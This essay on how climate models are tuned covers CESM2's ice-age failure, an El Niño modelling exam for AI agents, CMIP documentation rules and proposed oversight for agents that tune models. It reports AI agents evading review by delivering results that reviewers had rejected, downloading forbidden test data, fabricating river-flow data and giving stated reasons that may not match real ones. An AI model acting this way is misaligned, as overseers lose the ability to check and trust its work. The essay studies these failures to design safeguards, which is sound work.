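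Steele and Werndl also limit their argument by ruling out counting the same evidence twice. A detective who suspects a guest because of an earring found at the scene cannot cite the earring again as further proof. If a team chose the lower sensitivity in the second row of the table because of past warming, and then presented past warming as a separate validation, it would in effect multiply 2.3 by 2.3 and claim support of about 5 to 1. Modellers can easily do this by accident, because they may already have used the temperature record to judge which settings are plausible.

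Their other two limits concern predictions. Past data may have little bearing on a climate that nobody has experienced, and the true explanation may be missing from the models being compared. For instance, the table compares model versions with sensitivities of 2.8 and 7 °C, but both could represent clouds incorrectly. Steele and Werndl point out that splitting past data into a tuning set and a test set solves neither problem.

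Steele and Werndl's later work is somewhat more favorable to held-back evidence. *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) concludes that part of the case for using such evidence is supported by cross-validation, in which researchers fit a model to some of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat with different splits. *Model-Selection Theory* describes both the special status of unused data and the ban on double counting as "too crude".

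### An ice age that came out too cold

NCAR's climate model CESM2 reproduced twentieth-century warming well and simulated many features of the modern climate better than its predecessor, CESM1. But its climate sensitivity was above 5 °C, while earlier versions had ranged from 2 to 4 °C. Observations of the modern climate could not show whether the new value was realistic, because a strong response to greenhouse gases might be offsetting strong cooling from aerosols.

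Researchers therefore ran CESM2 under the conditions of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. They lowered the greenhouse gases, added the ice sheets and kept aerosols at their pre-industrial level. Without human-made aerosols, an exaggerated aerosol effect could no longer offset an exaggerated response to other changes.

*Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reports that the climate model CESM2 simulated the height of the last ice age as more than 11 °C colder than the preindustrial climate. Evidence from fossils and sediments points to about 6 °C. The paper attributes the excess cooling to how the model's clouds change the amount of sunlight reflected, and concludes that CESM2 probably projects too much future warming.

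Zhu, in *Update on the simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum using CESM2*, a set of slides from 2021, gives figures for both models.

| | CESM1 | CESM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-age forcing (W/m²) | −6.0 | −5.2 |
| λ, change in the balance per degree (W/m² per °C) | −0.88 | −0.48 |
| Ice-age cooling (°C) | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| Cloud feedback on sunlight in the ice age (W/m² per °C) | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| The same feedback with four times the carbon dioxide | 0.48 | 0.87 |

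Dividing the forcing by λ gives a cooling of about 6.8 °C for CESM1 and 10.8 °C for CESM2, close to the simulated values. CESM2 had the weaker forcing, so forcing cannot explain why it cooled more. Its cloud feedback was stronger by about 0.4 in both the cold and the warm simulations, which suggests that the ice-age error also matters for the future.

The researchers then replaced individual cloud formulas with older ones, using a coarser grid to save computing time.

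| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0, not yet settled | 6.1 |
| Older formula for ice formation | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Older formulas for cloud droplets, ice and rain | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Older formulas for turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9, not yet settled | 6.2 |
| Alternative rain formula | 7.0, not yet settled | 5.2 |
| Entire atmosphere from CESM1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |

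The results suggested that the problem lay in ice formation and other small-scale cloud processes. The team later found that a limit on the number of ice crystals had remained in the program after developers introduced a new formula for ice formation. With the limit in place, new ice made the existing crystals heavier instead of adding more of them, so they fell too quickly. Removing the limit alone produced far too many crystals, so the team also shortened the time step for the small-scale cloud processes from 600 to 75 seconds.

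The revised version had a climate sensitivity of about 3.9 °C, down from 5.3 °C, and the cooling caused by aerosols' effect on clouds fell from 1.7 to 1.3 watts per square metre. It still reproduced historical warming about as well as the original did. Evidence from the ice age could distinguish the two versions, even though the modern record could not.

The cause of the failure is less certain than the failure itself. Other researchers tried different formulas for one kind of ice formation in CESM2, while adjusting another process to keep the global ratio of liquid to ice in clouds close to satellite observations. The cloud feedback remained strong with every formula, and even when they switched this kind of ice formation off. They concluded that CESM2's high sensitivity reflects a more realistic mixture of liquid and ice, which the faulty limit had helped to produce by accident. If they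 are right, removing the limit could correct one error but bring back another.

The ice age is also an imperfect guide to future warming. Its ice sheets amplified cooling outside the tropics, where feedbacks make the climate more responsive, so each unit of forcing had more effect than it would today. Researchers who corrected for this estimated a sensitivity of 2.4 °C from the ice age alone, with a 90 per cent range of 1.4 to 5.0 °C. The correction makes a sensitivity above 5 °C look less plausible.

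The team used the ice age to choose a new version of the model, so the ice age could no longer serve as an independent test of that version. A new test would need a different climate. Zhu suggests in slides using warm periods such as the Eocene, about 50 million years ago.

### An exam for agents that build El Niño models

No published study appears to have run a test like this on a climate model tuned by an agent. *SCIEXAM FOR ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest. Its benchmark is for much smaller models and never shows agents their scores. ENSO is the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, which covers both El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña.

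Each agent had to write equations for five quantities: sea surface temperature in the central and the eastern Pacific, the depth of the warm upper layer in the west, an ocean current and the wind. The equations combine predictable changes with random disturbances, which represent weather. The agents received observations from 1980 to 2014 and had six hours for three phases of work.

- **Phase A: data.** The agent turned raw observations into five monthly series. It could start modelling only after these matched a correct version, so all the agents worked from the same data.
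- **Phase B: diagnostics.** The agent wrote programs to measure how far a model was from the observations. It had up to 90 minutes and a one-sentence description of each aspect that the final exam would cover, but no formulas or thresholds.
- **Phase C: modelling.** The researchers froze the diagnostics, so the agent could run them but not change them. It then built and revised its model with these programs as its only feedback.

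Freezing the diagnostics guards against self-serving checks, and hiding the official scores guards against specification gaming.

After the run, separate programs graded each model in three ways:

- **Statistics.** The model ran freely for 2,300 simulated years, and the graders compared the strength, timing and variety of its events with the record from 1950 to 2019.
- **Reconstruction.** The graders gave the model the two temperature series for 1980 to 2014 and had it estimate the other three quantities, then did the reverse. A model can do this well only if it links the quantities realistically.
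- **Forecasts.** The model predicted temperatures up to 12 months ahead from each month between January 2015 and December 2023. Its score was the reduction in error compared with persistence, the assumption that nothing changes.

The total score weights statistics at 0.3, reconstruction at 0.3 and forecasts at 0.4. The statistics score gives equal weight to the average score across five groups of measures and the lowest score among them. If a model scores 0.8 on four groups and 0.2 on the fifth, its average is 0.68 but its statistics score is 0.44. This makes it harder to offset one badly simulated feature with several good ones.

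Zhang and colleagues also graded a published model that Zhang had developed with a different team in 2024. The last column of the table shows the best score among the copies the researchers saved during each run.

| System | Statistics | Reconstruction | Forecasts | Final total | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.715 | 0.639 | 0.274 | 0.515 | 0.531 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.620 | 0.570 | 0.305 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
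| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.306 | 0.443 | 0.466 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.530 | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.548 | 0.589 | 0.247 | 0.440 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.412 | 0.595 | 0.252 | 0.403 | 0.404 |
| *Published model* | 0.727 | 0.323 | 0.157 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.406 | 0.503 | 0.241 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.418 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.351 | 0.452 |
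| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.285 | 0.530 | 0.251 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.238 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.118 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.120 |

Six of the twelve agents beat the published model, mainly on reconstruction and forecasts. The published model still had the best statistics, so it would have ranked first on statistics alone. Its developers had used observations from all three test periods, which should have helped it, but they did not know it would be graded on this combination of scores. The agents had at least a rough description of the combination. Each agent ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

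Only the forecasts use a period that was entirely new to the agents. The reconstruction test covers the same years as the agents' data, and the statistics test uses a record that overlaps with those years. These two tests can still expose a model that fits for the wrong reasons, because they examine behaviour the agents may not have tuned, but they are weaker than a test on new data.

The gap between the last two columns shows how a team could spoil its held-back evidence by using it to choose a model. Claude Opus 5 had a model that scored 0.508 on the hidden measure but finished with one that scored 0.440. The agent could not have known which scored better, although the researchers had told it that its best copy would count, to encourage it to experiment. Zhang and colleagues compare the final models because choosing the best copies would mean selecting on the test itself. If they had chosen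 the best copies, eight agents would have beaten the published model.

### Two mechanisms with almost the same score

El Niño events in the eastern Pacific tend to be stronger than La Niña events, and scientists disagree about why. One explanation is that the ocean and atmosphere respond nonlinearly, for example because winds react more strongly to warm water than to cold. Another is that random disturbances grow when the water is warm, which can produce the same imbalance even if everything else in a model is linear.

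Zhang and colleagues looked for these mechanisms in the nine models that beat or came close to the published one. They removed groups of terms from each model, refitted the remaining parameters and regraded the result. They kept a simpler version if it preserved the imbalance between warm and cold events, at least 95 per cent of the total score and at least 90 per cent of each part of the score. Four models reduced to the version with growing disturbances and five to the nonlinear one.

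GPT-5.5's model could be reduced to either mechanism with little change in score. The nonlinear version scored 0.398 and the version with growing disturbances scored 0.395, compared with 0.403 for the original. Equifinality therefore applies to the equations as well as the parameters, and three kinds of hidden test did not resolve it. Either mechanism, or some mixture of them, could be right. If the two respond differently to a warmer ocean, the exam gives no basis for choosing between their projections.

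In three other models, the researchers could remove both mechanisms and still stay within the limits on the scores. The simplified models produced warm and cold events of nearly equal strength, which is plainly wrong. The researchers caught this only because they themselves compared the distribution of temperatures with observations. So someone needs to check the model's behaviour as well as its hidden scores.

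### When more data led to a worse model

Claude Fable 5.1, the highest-scoring system, also did three extra runs in which the researchers changed what information it had.

| Information available | Best total | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Task materials only | 0.531 | 0.515 |
| Task materials with the calendar years hidden | 0.482 | 0.463 |
| Web access to literature and data | 0.475 | 0.386 |
| Web access to literature only | 0.528 | 0.406 |

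The agent had access to data on the web, where it found a list of events from an index that forecasters use. It tuned its model to that list instead of the observations it had received, and its best score was the lowest of the four runs. Freezing the diagnostics did not prevent this, because an agent can tune to the wrong target without changing its checks.

The different index may not explain the whole decline. The run with literature alone also finished far below its best, and one run of each kind is too few to tell how much scores vary by chance. Still, an outside index can define events differently or cover different years, so a close match to it does not guarantee a match to the observations the model is supposed to reproduce.

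### Evidence the agent may already have read

Observations withheld from tuning and kept out of the agent's working folder may still be in its language model's training data. The exam's forecasts begin in 2015, and the training data of any language model from 2026 probably includes a great deal about the strong El Niño of 2015 to 2016.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on recall by replacing every calendar year in the data and instructions with a relative label in one run. The agent's final score fell from 0.515 to 0.463, still well above the published model's 0.378. They argue that recall would help little anyway, because a model with a few dozen numbers cannot store the observed record.

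This is good evidence that the agent did not need the dates to build a competitive model, but it does not rule out some benefit from memory. The drop of 0.052 could reflect lost knowledge or ordinary variation between runs, and only repeated runs could show which. Hiding the years also leaves the shape of the record intact, including the exceptionally strong El Niños of 1982 to 1983 and 1997 to 1998, which an agent might recognize. An agent can also benefit from memory without recalling any dates, because researchers have used observations since 2015 to decide which equations work, and their papers may be in its training data.

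Human modellers have the same problem with the record of past warming. Whether a person or an agent tuned the model, the cleanest test uses observations made after the model is finished. Collecting enough of them takes a few years for El Niño and decades for long-term warming.

### Many observations, few independent tests

Passing several tests is strong evidence only if a wrong model could pass one and still fail the others. In Steele and Werndl's account, researchers can multiply the support from two observations only when the observations are independent, which climate observations often aren't.

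Sometimes a held-back quantity follows from the targets by arithmetic. Suppose a team tunes a model to reflect 100 of the 340 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight and keep a surplus of 0.8. The model must then radiate 340 − 100 − 0.8 = 239.2 watts per square metre as heat. If the team held back the observed heat radiation as a test, the model would pass automatically, whether or not its clouds were right.

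More often the overlap is partial. For n observations whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the number of independent observations that would determine their average equally well is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty observations with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair give about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Temperatures at neighbouring places or in successive months can be this strongly correlated.

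The El Niño exam has the same limitation. Forecasts from 108 starting months, at 12 lead times and for two regions, give 2,592 comparisons, but these cover only a few major events, chiefly the El Niño of 2015 to 2016, the La Niña of 2020 to 2023 and the El Niño of 2023 to 2024. A model that happens to suit those events could score well in hundreds of comparisons and still forecast the next event poorly.

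The number of held-back observations is a poor guide to the strength of a test. The ice-age test of CESM2 relied mainly on one global temperature estimate, with an uncertainty of more than a degree either way. It still revealed a problem that comparisons with a long and precise modern record had not, because the ice age had no human aerosols to offset the model's strong response.

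## What modellers disclose about tuning

A climate model's match to observations counts for less if its developers tuned the model to them, so anyone judging the model needs to know which observations they used. For years this was hard to find out. Modelling groups submit their simulations to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which did not require them to document tuning in its fifth round, around 2012. Hourdin and colleagues note that readers could at best find a group's tuning strategy in its journal articles. The sixth round included questions about tuning, but the seventh seems to have left them out.

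### What 23 centres reported

Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres in August and September 2014, shortly before a workshop on tuning. Each centre gave one set of answers, usually after several people had discussed them. All but one said they adjust parameters to get properties such as the radiation balance right.

| Practice or opinion | Share of centres (%) |
|---|---|
| Adjusts parameters in runs of the atmosphere and land alone | 83 |
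| Adjusts parameters in full pre-industrial runs | 74 |
| Adjusts parameters in single-column models | 44 |
| Rates the top-of-atmosphere balance as decisive | 70 |
| Rates global surface temperature as decisive | 26 |
| Often adjusts the formulas for cloud droplets and ice | 65 |
| Often adjusts convection | 52 |
| Thinks it justified to tune global temperature or the radiation balance | 91 |
| Thinks it justified to tune the amount of sea ice | 70 |
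| Thinks it justified to tune the climate's natural variability | 52 |

Fewer than half the centres used single-column models to tune individual processes. Centres also differed in their tuning targets. The poll listed 26 possible targets, and only eight were very important or decisive for at least 35 per cent of centres. Readers therefore can't guess a particular model's targets from common practice, except for the radiation balance.

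Every centre polled agreed at least somewhat that tuning is justified. Hourdin and colleagues caution that these groups were attending a meeting on tuning, so the poll may have missed groups with more doubts.

### Why modellers said so little

Hourdin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why modellers say little about tuning, though neither is a result of the poll. Many modellers regard tuning as tinkering, closer to engineering than to science, and not worth recording in a journal. Some may also fear that disclosing it would help people who reject climate projections, since tuning can look like "an unspeakable way to compensate for model errors".

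Keeping quiet for that second reason can easily backfire. If several groups present their models' agreement with past warming as a success, and the public later learns that some of them had tuned their models to that warming, outsiders can't tell which groups did. The discovery then casts doubt on all of them, including those that never used the record, and critics can fairly say that the groups left out something readers needed to judge the evidence.

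In reply, modellers mainly defend tuning itself. Hourdin and colleagues argue that some compensation of errors is probably unavoidable, and even desirable, in current models, because most of the simulated climate depends on getting the energy balance right. The balance has to be right to within a few tenths of a watt per square metre, but skipping the radiation calculation at some time steps, a common way to save computing time, causes an error of several watts. No group could therefore get the balance right without adjusting something.

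This is a good answer to the charge that tuning is improper, but it doesn't justify modellers' silence about tuning. Hourdin and colleagues themselves say it is essential for groups to document any decision that affects a model's forcing or its response to forcing.

They also point out that disclosure has a limit, because developers work on a model for years and even they find it hard to be certain that past warming never influenced a choice. If a team stopped changing a sensitive parameter once the match with past warming looked good, its statement that it did not tune to past warming would be sincere but incomplete.

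### What Hourdin and colleagues recommended

They recommended that every group in CMIP6 write a document about its tuning, and that CMIP refer users to it when they access the group's data. The document would cover:

- the tuning of individual formulas, of components such as the ocean, and of the full model
- the weight given to overall performance compared with the realism of individual processes, and any conflict between the two
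- how the group achieved the energy balance, and whether this took a final adjustment of the full model
- how far the group used the twentieth-century trend, and any adjustment to forcing or feedbacks
- any parameter that the group struggled with or pushed to its limit

Hourdin and colleagues also suggested that groups publish two or more versions of a model that differ only in their tuning. A group might change a parameter that affects climate sensitivity, keeping both within an acceptable range, and then retune everything else to the same targets.

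This last suggestion is probably the most useful for finding compensating errors, because two versions of a model that respond differently to carbon dioxide can reveal a compensation the team never suspected. A written account can include only the compensations the team knows about.

### What CMIP6 asked

CMIP6 collected model descriptions through a project called Earth System Documentation (ES-DOC). In a template from ES-DOC (2018), the form for the model as a whole had six questions on tuning.

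| Subject of the question | Answer required? |
|---|---|
| General description, including the main targets, the weight given to performance and to processes, and parameters pushed to their limits | Yes |
| Global averages used in tuning | No |
| Regional measures used in tuning | No |
| Observed trends used in tuning, such as those of the twentieth century | No |
| How the group achieved the energy balance | Yes |
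| How the group achieved the freshwater balance | Yes |

Much of the wording of the six questions closely follows the recommendations of Hourdin and colleagues. But the question about trends, which matters most for judging a model's match to past warming, was optional. If a group left it blank, a reader could not tell whether it had used no trends or had skipped the question. None of the questions asked for tuned values, rejected settings, or adjustments to aerosol forcing or sensitivity.

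In *Tuning CMIP6 extension*, a request to extend the form, sea-ice specialists proposed asking which parameters a group had adjusted, in which simulations, and towards what state, such as a certain ice thickness or a trend at the end of the twentieth century. A reader could then tell whether a model showed a realistic loss of Arctic ice because it had been tuned to do so.

There seems to be no published count of how many groups answered the tuning questions. For the documentation as a whole, ES-DOC (2021) reported that coverage of CMIP6 was "lower than hoped". According to CMIP's *Essential Model Documentation* (2024), which announced the form for the next round, completion was low because groups found the work too time-consuming and lacked the resources for it. Users said they had to contact modelling centres directly. The low completion isn't surprising, since the CMIP6 form for the model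 as a whole had 85 items, 42 of them compulsory.

### What CMIP7 asks

For the seventh round, CMIP replaced the long form with a much shorter one, the Essential Model Documentation (EMD), and made it compulsory. Version 1.0 came out on 8 December 2025.

CMIP7's Essential Model Documentation (EMD) appears to have no field for tuning. CMIP (2026) lists ten fields for the model as a whole. Seven are required: the model's name, family, year of release and calendar, the parts of the climate system it simulates, the components that simulate them, and at least one publication. The three optional fields are a general description, a list of parts that the group prescribes instead of simulating, and a list of parts that it leaves out. In its guidance for modellers, CMIP outlines the remaining sections, which cover the individual components, their grids and further publications, without mentioning tuning.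 *Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7*, an early draft by Hassell and Levavasseur (2024), had no question about tuning either.

A group may still mention tuning in a general description or cite an article about it, but none of the listed fields requires this. The official summary of *Essential Model Documentation (EMD)* (2025) states that the form should not burden the groups, and refers readers to the cited publications for more detail. For tuning, this is largely a return to CMIP5, when readers depended on whether a group had chosen to write an article.

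There is a reasonable case for the short form. CMIP6 asked good questions but got too few answers. In CMIP7, groups cannot publish their data until reviewers have accepted their EMD, a rule that CMIP (2026) repeated in a June update to groups. A long tuning questionnaire could therefore have delayed the data or led groups to write meaningless answers.

That is an argument against a long questionnaire, but one required yes-or-no question would add little work. It could ask whether groups had used past warming to tune the model or to choose between versions. CMIP could also send out a separate form on tuning, since it already collects some information outside the EMD. Earlier in 2026, for example, it sent groups a spreadsheet about the energy their computers use.

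Med-CORDEX, a project that compares regional climate models of the Mediterranean, has added a heading for tuning to a template based on the EMD. The two-sentence sample answer says that the developers tuned the atmosphere by history matching and did not tune the river model. This is better than nothing, but it doesn't name any targets or parameters, so a heading without more specific questions may not achieve much.

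By leaving out tuning, the new form also omits information needed to reconstruct a model run, although CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* states that a record of a model's component versions and grids is "enough to reconstruct what was run". The three versions of GFDL's CM3 differed only in cloud parameters but had very different aerosol effects. Their records could be identical except for a name or version number, and a reader would have no way of knowing what that number stood for.

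### What readers can do with an open account

The Max Planck team disclosed much more about tuning MPI-ESM1.2 than any of these forms requires. Mauritsen and Roeckner published the team's target for climate sensitivity, the reasons for it, the parameter that lowered sensitivity most, and the side effects of the alternatives. They also reported a setback during the tuning.

Researchers who compare models can use this to avoid rewarding the model for a match its developers aimed at. Suppose a study gives each model the weight

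w = exp(−d² / 2s²)

where d is the model's error in past warming and s, the error the study tolerates, is 0.2 °C. A model tuned to within 0.05 °C of the record gets a weight of 0.97. An untuned model that misses by 0.25 °C gets 0.46, so the tuned model counts for about twice as much in the combined projection. If its developers could have reached the same match with a different sensitivity, it hasn't earned that advantage. A researcher who knows about the tuning can weight the models by some other observation.

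The account also shows where an error might be. A sceptical reader can compare observations with the clouds that the team changed, without having to search the whole model. A group with access to the code could also reverse the main change, retune the energy balance and run both versions under ice-age conditions.

None of this settles the dispute over whether the lower sensitivity hides another error. A journal article also has room for only the main decisions, so readers would need a record of the runs the team tried and dropped to learn how many other settings matched about as well.

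### What changes when an agent does the tuning

When an agent does the tuning, keeping a record of it takes very little effort, because the program that starts each simulation can save the settings, the scores and the agent's stated reason.

An agent's tuning log may be too long for anyone to read. If the agent runs 500 trials and writes 400 words about each, the log contains 200,000 words and would take about 14 hours to read at 240 words a minute. By comparison, CMIP expects each review of an EMD submission to take about five minutes.

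Reading a random sample would reveal common problems but not rare ones. If 25 of the 500 entries contain a bad decision, a reader who picks 30 entries has about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If a single decision caused the compensating error, the chance is only 6 per cent. So the log needs an index of the entries most worth reading, and a program separate from the agent can produce it. The index could list every trial in which:

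- a parameter came close to the edge of its allowed range
- the total score improved but a measure of an individual process got worse
- the agent rejected a setting that scored almost as well as the final one

An agent's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones, as Google's accidental training run suggests. Human explanations have a similar weakness, since developers can't always be sure what influenced them.

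A reader can still test whether an agent's stated reason is correct without knowing whether it is sincere, provided the agent writes down what it expects before each run, as the cosmology agent did. Suppose that in the simple cloud model the cloud fraction is 0.63 and the reflectivity is 0.40, so the clouds reflect 85.7 watts per square metre against a target of 81.6. The agent changes a parameter and predicts that this will reduce the cloud fraction to 0.60, bringing the total down to 81.6. The total does fall to 81.6, but the cloud fraction stays at 0.63 and the reflectivity drops to 0.381.

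The trial's score came out exactly as planned, but the comparison with the prediction shows that the change worked for a different reason from the one the agent gave. If the model did have too much cloud, as the agent said, it now has a compensating error.

### The contents of a useful record

No published standard seems to specify what a record of an agent's tuning should contain. The fields below are based on the recommendations of Hourdin and colleagues, the CMIP6 questions, and the problems that agents have shown in tests. The last column shows how much of each field the CMIP6 form for the whole model already covered.

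| Field | Contents | In the CMIP6 form? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Purpose of the model, version of the code, all parameter values before tuning | Code version only, optional |
| Agent | Language model and version, full instructions, files and tools it could use | No |
| Targets | Each observation with its source, tolerance and weight, and who chose it and when | Partly |
| Held-back evidence | Observations kept out of tuning, and each occasion on which anyone tested the model on them | No |
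| Parameters | Those the agent could vary, their allowed ranges and the evidence for the ranges | Only values pushed to their limits |
| Trials | Settings, scores and process measures for every run, including failed ones | No |
| Predictions and reasons | What the agent expected before each run, and why it kept or rejected the setting | No |
| Near-equal alternatives | Other settings that matched about as well, with their clouds, aerosol forcing and sensitivity | No |
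| Changes of plan | Any change to targets, ranges or equations, and who approved it | No |
| Energy balance | The final adjustments, and whether the values still passed the process tests | How the group achieved it |
| Past warming | Whether anyone tuned to it, looked at it or used it to choose between versions | Trends used in tuning, optional |
| Deliberate compensations | Errors that the team offset on purpose, and what to undo if someone corrects them | No |
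| Acceptance | Who approved the final model, and which parts of the record they had read | No |

The program that runs the simulations should record the settings and scores in the trials field, because two coding agents in the study by Li, Zhu and colleagues invented river flows. The agent should add only its predictions and reasons.

The disclosed instructions need to be complete, because a reader should know about even a passing remark on the expected climate sensitivity before treating a result close to that value as independent support. The record of past warming is almost certainly in the language model's training data, so a team can't claim to have withheld it from the agent. The team can report only whether the agent had access to the climate model's simulated warming and could therefore compare it with the record.

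The field for near-equal alternatives is the most informative one about compensating errors. If an agent submits Model B and the record also lists Model A, readers can see that the target did not determine the amount of cloud. Estimating each alternative's climate sensitivity takes extra simulations, but a group could do this for a handful of versions with the Max Planck team's overnight shortcut.

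A group in CMIP7 could publish such a record without waiting for a new form. The EMD requires at least one reference, and the draft by Hassell and Levavasseur accepts technical reports if they have a DOI, a permanent identifier for a document. The group could deposit the full log with a short summary, get a DOI for it and cite it alongside the article that describes the model.

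## Oversight requirements for agents that tune models

The following eight requirements are a proposal, not an existing standard. They apply when an agent chooses parameter values for a simulation model and someone intends to rely on the result.

1. People fix the targets, parameter ranges and diagnostics before the run.
2. The agent cannot alter or read the final evaluation.
3. The model meets process constraints before the agent tunes it to global targets.
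4. The team holds back some evidence.
5. The agent returns a range of acceptable models, not one.
6. The team checks each finalist for cancelling errors and for its response to changed conditions.
7. The team publishes the full record.
8. A named scientist approves the result.

Two climate projects from 2026 already follow parts of this list, although tuning was not the main purpose of either.

### legoESM: agents under a written specification

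*legoESM*, from October 2026, describes a climate model that AI agents wrote almost entirely, in nine months. The model has about 620,000 lines of code and 824,000 lines of tests. Scientists first wrote a specification that fixed the conserved quantities, the units, the permitted formulas and the standard each component had to meet. Automatic checks enforced parts of the specification, for example by requiring all code to take physical constants from one central list. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the code, and OpenAI's Codex, an agent from a separate model family, reviewed every substantial change. Where a trusted older model existed, the developers used it as a reference solution.

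The developers found that, without supervision, agents added unnecessary features, used computing time on irrelevant work and often lost track of the goal.

The new ocean code could also agree with a reference model to three or four digits across most of the ocean and still be badly wrong in a few cells next to underwater slopes. These slopes help set the strength of the current around Antarctica. Comparing the models point by point hid the errors. The team found them by adding up each term of the equations over whole regions and comparing the two models term by term.

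These safeguards mainly test whether the code solves the intended equations, not whether the parameters are right. The developers also tuned the humidity at which clouds form so that the simulated planet reflects about 30 per cent of incoming sunlight, as Earth does. As with the invented Models A and B, matching that target alone doesn't establish that the model has the right amount of cloud. The developers have left full calibration of the global atmosphere for later and acknowledge that calibration doesn't remove structural error.

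### CMIP-Forge: reviewers that the agent could ignore

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that analyses climate model output. A worker agent plans the analysis and writes the code. Before any code runs, a program scans it for known mistakes, such as filling a variable named after a climate model with random numbers. Two reviewer models from different families then criticize the code, the figures and automatically recorded statistics.

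The review clearly helped in one of seven demonstrations. The agent had ranked climate models by whether their El Niño variability rose and fell in the same years as in reality, but freely running models aren't expected to reproduce that timing. After a reviewer objected, the agent compared the overall distribution of variability instead, and different models ranked highest.

Other sessions went wrong in ways that matter for tuning:

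- Reviewers sometimes invented physical constraints that sounded plausible. When both made the same false criticism, the worker gave in and introduced errors into correct code.
- In four of the seven demonstrations, the worker acknowledged a request for changes but never resubmitted the corrected code.
- In another, it sent the reviewers a placeholder comment instead of its analysis. Both rejected it, and the worker delivered its final answer anyway. The published numbers came from a real analysis earlier in the session, but the reviewers had not approved that analysis.

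The worker could bypass the reviewers because it controlled what they saw and when the session ended. A separate program could instead send reviewers the exact code that ran and block the result until they accept it. That would not stop reviewers from making false criticisms. Pantiukhin and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to supply evidence that others can check, and adding an arbiter that settles disputes by running small experiments, but they have not built either.

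### Setting the goal in advance

An agent that can choose its targets or diagnostics can choose ones that make its model look good. It can also depart from its own criteria without anyone noticing. In the CMIP-Forge demonstration on global temperature, the agent measured how well ten climate models matched past decades, then picked five for projections. One of the five ranked seventh on that measure.

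*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) shows how a team can set its tuning goal in advance. The researchers tuned a simulation of group discussions. Before running it, they publicly registered their plan and set aside 100 of their 500 real groups for testing. They also published digital fingerprints of the list of test groups and the list of remaining groups, so that nobody could later move a group from one to the other. They allowed themselves to tune two settings to a single target, the share of groups whose answers improved.

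A climate model needs more targets than that, and choosing them takes experts' time. In *Toward machine-assisted tuning*, Hourdin and colleagues turned years of hand-tuning a French model into 14 numerical targets and allowed ranges for 18 parameters. They consider it an advantage that this forces developers to state their choices as numbers. Every parameter the agent can change should have an allowed range, because an agent may decide which ones to adjust, as one did in the cosmology study by Tirapongprasert and Ho.

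The main difficulty with fixing a plan in advance is that modellers learn what matters while they tune. The Max Planck team changed its goal when it found that its model had a climate sensitivity of 7 °C, and a rigid plan would have prevented that sensible decision. So people should be able to change the plan during a run, but the agent should not. The team should record each change and stop treating any evidence that prompted it as an independent test.

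### Sealing the evaluation and holding back evidence

Telling an agent not to look at the test data is not enough. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that was told to avoid the test data for a protein-prediction task but downloaded it anyway. An audit agent, a separate AI system that inspects the research record, later traced some stored predictions to the download. The team restored the project to its state at the end of the fifth round, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the system's files and repeated the later work.

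Test results can also influence an agent's report without any download. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two automated research systems. Neither system trained its models on test data, but the part of each that chose which experiments to report had access to the test scores. It favoured experiments with good test scores even when their other results were weak.

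Keeping the final tests away from the agent takes little work. In the cancer study by Gómez-Guillén and colleagues, a separate program already ran every simulation, and a team can put the final tests on an account that the agent cannot access. The agent still needs scores to tune the model, so the team needs a separate set of tests for tuning.

A sealed folder can hide the details of the tests and what counts as passing, as the El Niño exam did, but not public observations that the language model may have seen in training.

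Holding back evidence guards against a model that fits its targets for the wrong reasons. But the team then can't use that evidence to constrain parameters, which is a real loss when the record is short. Evidence from a different climate is often the best choice to hold back, because few teams would tune to it anyway. The ice-age test that CESM2 failed, for example, left all the modern targets available for tuning.

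### Constraining processes first

Process constraints stop an agent from correcting a global total by making one part of the model badly wrong. *Are general circulation models obsolete?* describes tuning each parameterization separately, then refining the tuning in the full model, as a normal part of model development. The proposal adds a program that enforces the limits from the separate tuning during that refinement. Most of the work is producing good reference simulations, since history matching in a single column takes little computation.

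Tuning a process separately doesn't always improve it. The legoESM developers calibrated ten convection schemes against detailed simulations at three sea temperatures. One scheme's error fell to about a third of its original value, but most changed little. Two performed slightly worse than with their default settings, and their tuned values depended on the random starting point. These results are a good reason to use the process stage to rule out bad values rather than to pick final ones. If the full model later needs a value that was ruled out, a scientist can allow it and record why.

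### Several finalists, tested in another climate

Hourdin and colleagues show that a single best model can leave out large differences among versions that also meet the tuning targets. They ran 630 two-year simulations of the French atmosphere model with different parameters. Only 23 met all 14 targets to within three times the stated tolerance, and nine of those also came within 0.5 watts per square metre of the desired energy balance. The estimated climate sensitivity of those nine ranged from 2.7 to 4.6 °C.

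The team then connected four of the versions to an ocean model and measured their climate sensitivity with the standard method. It ranged from 3.7 to 5.3 °C, compared with 4.6 °C for the centre's released version. The versions with the lowest and highest sensitivity simulated today's climate about as well as the released one.

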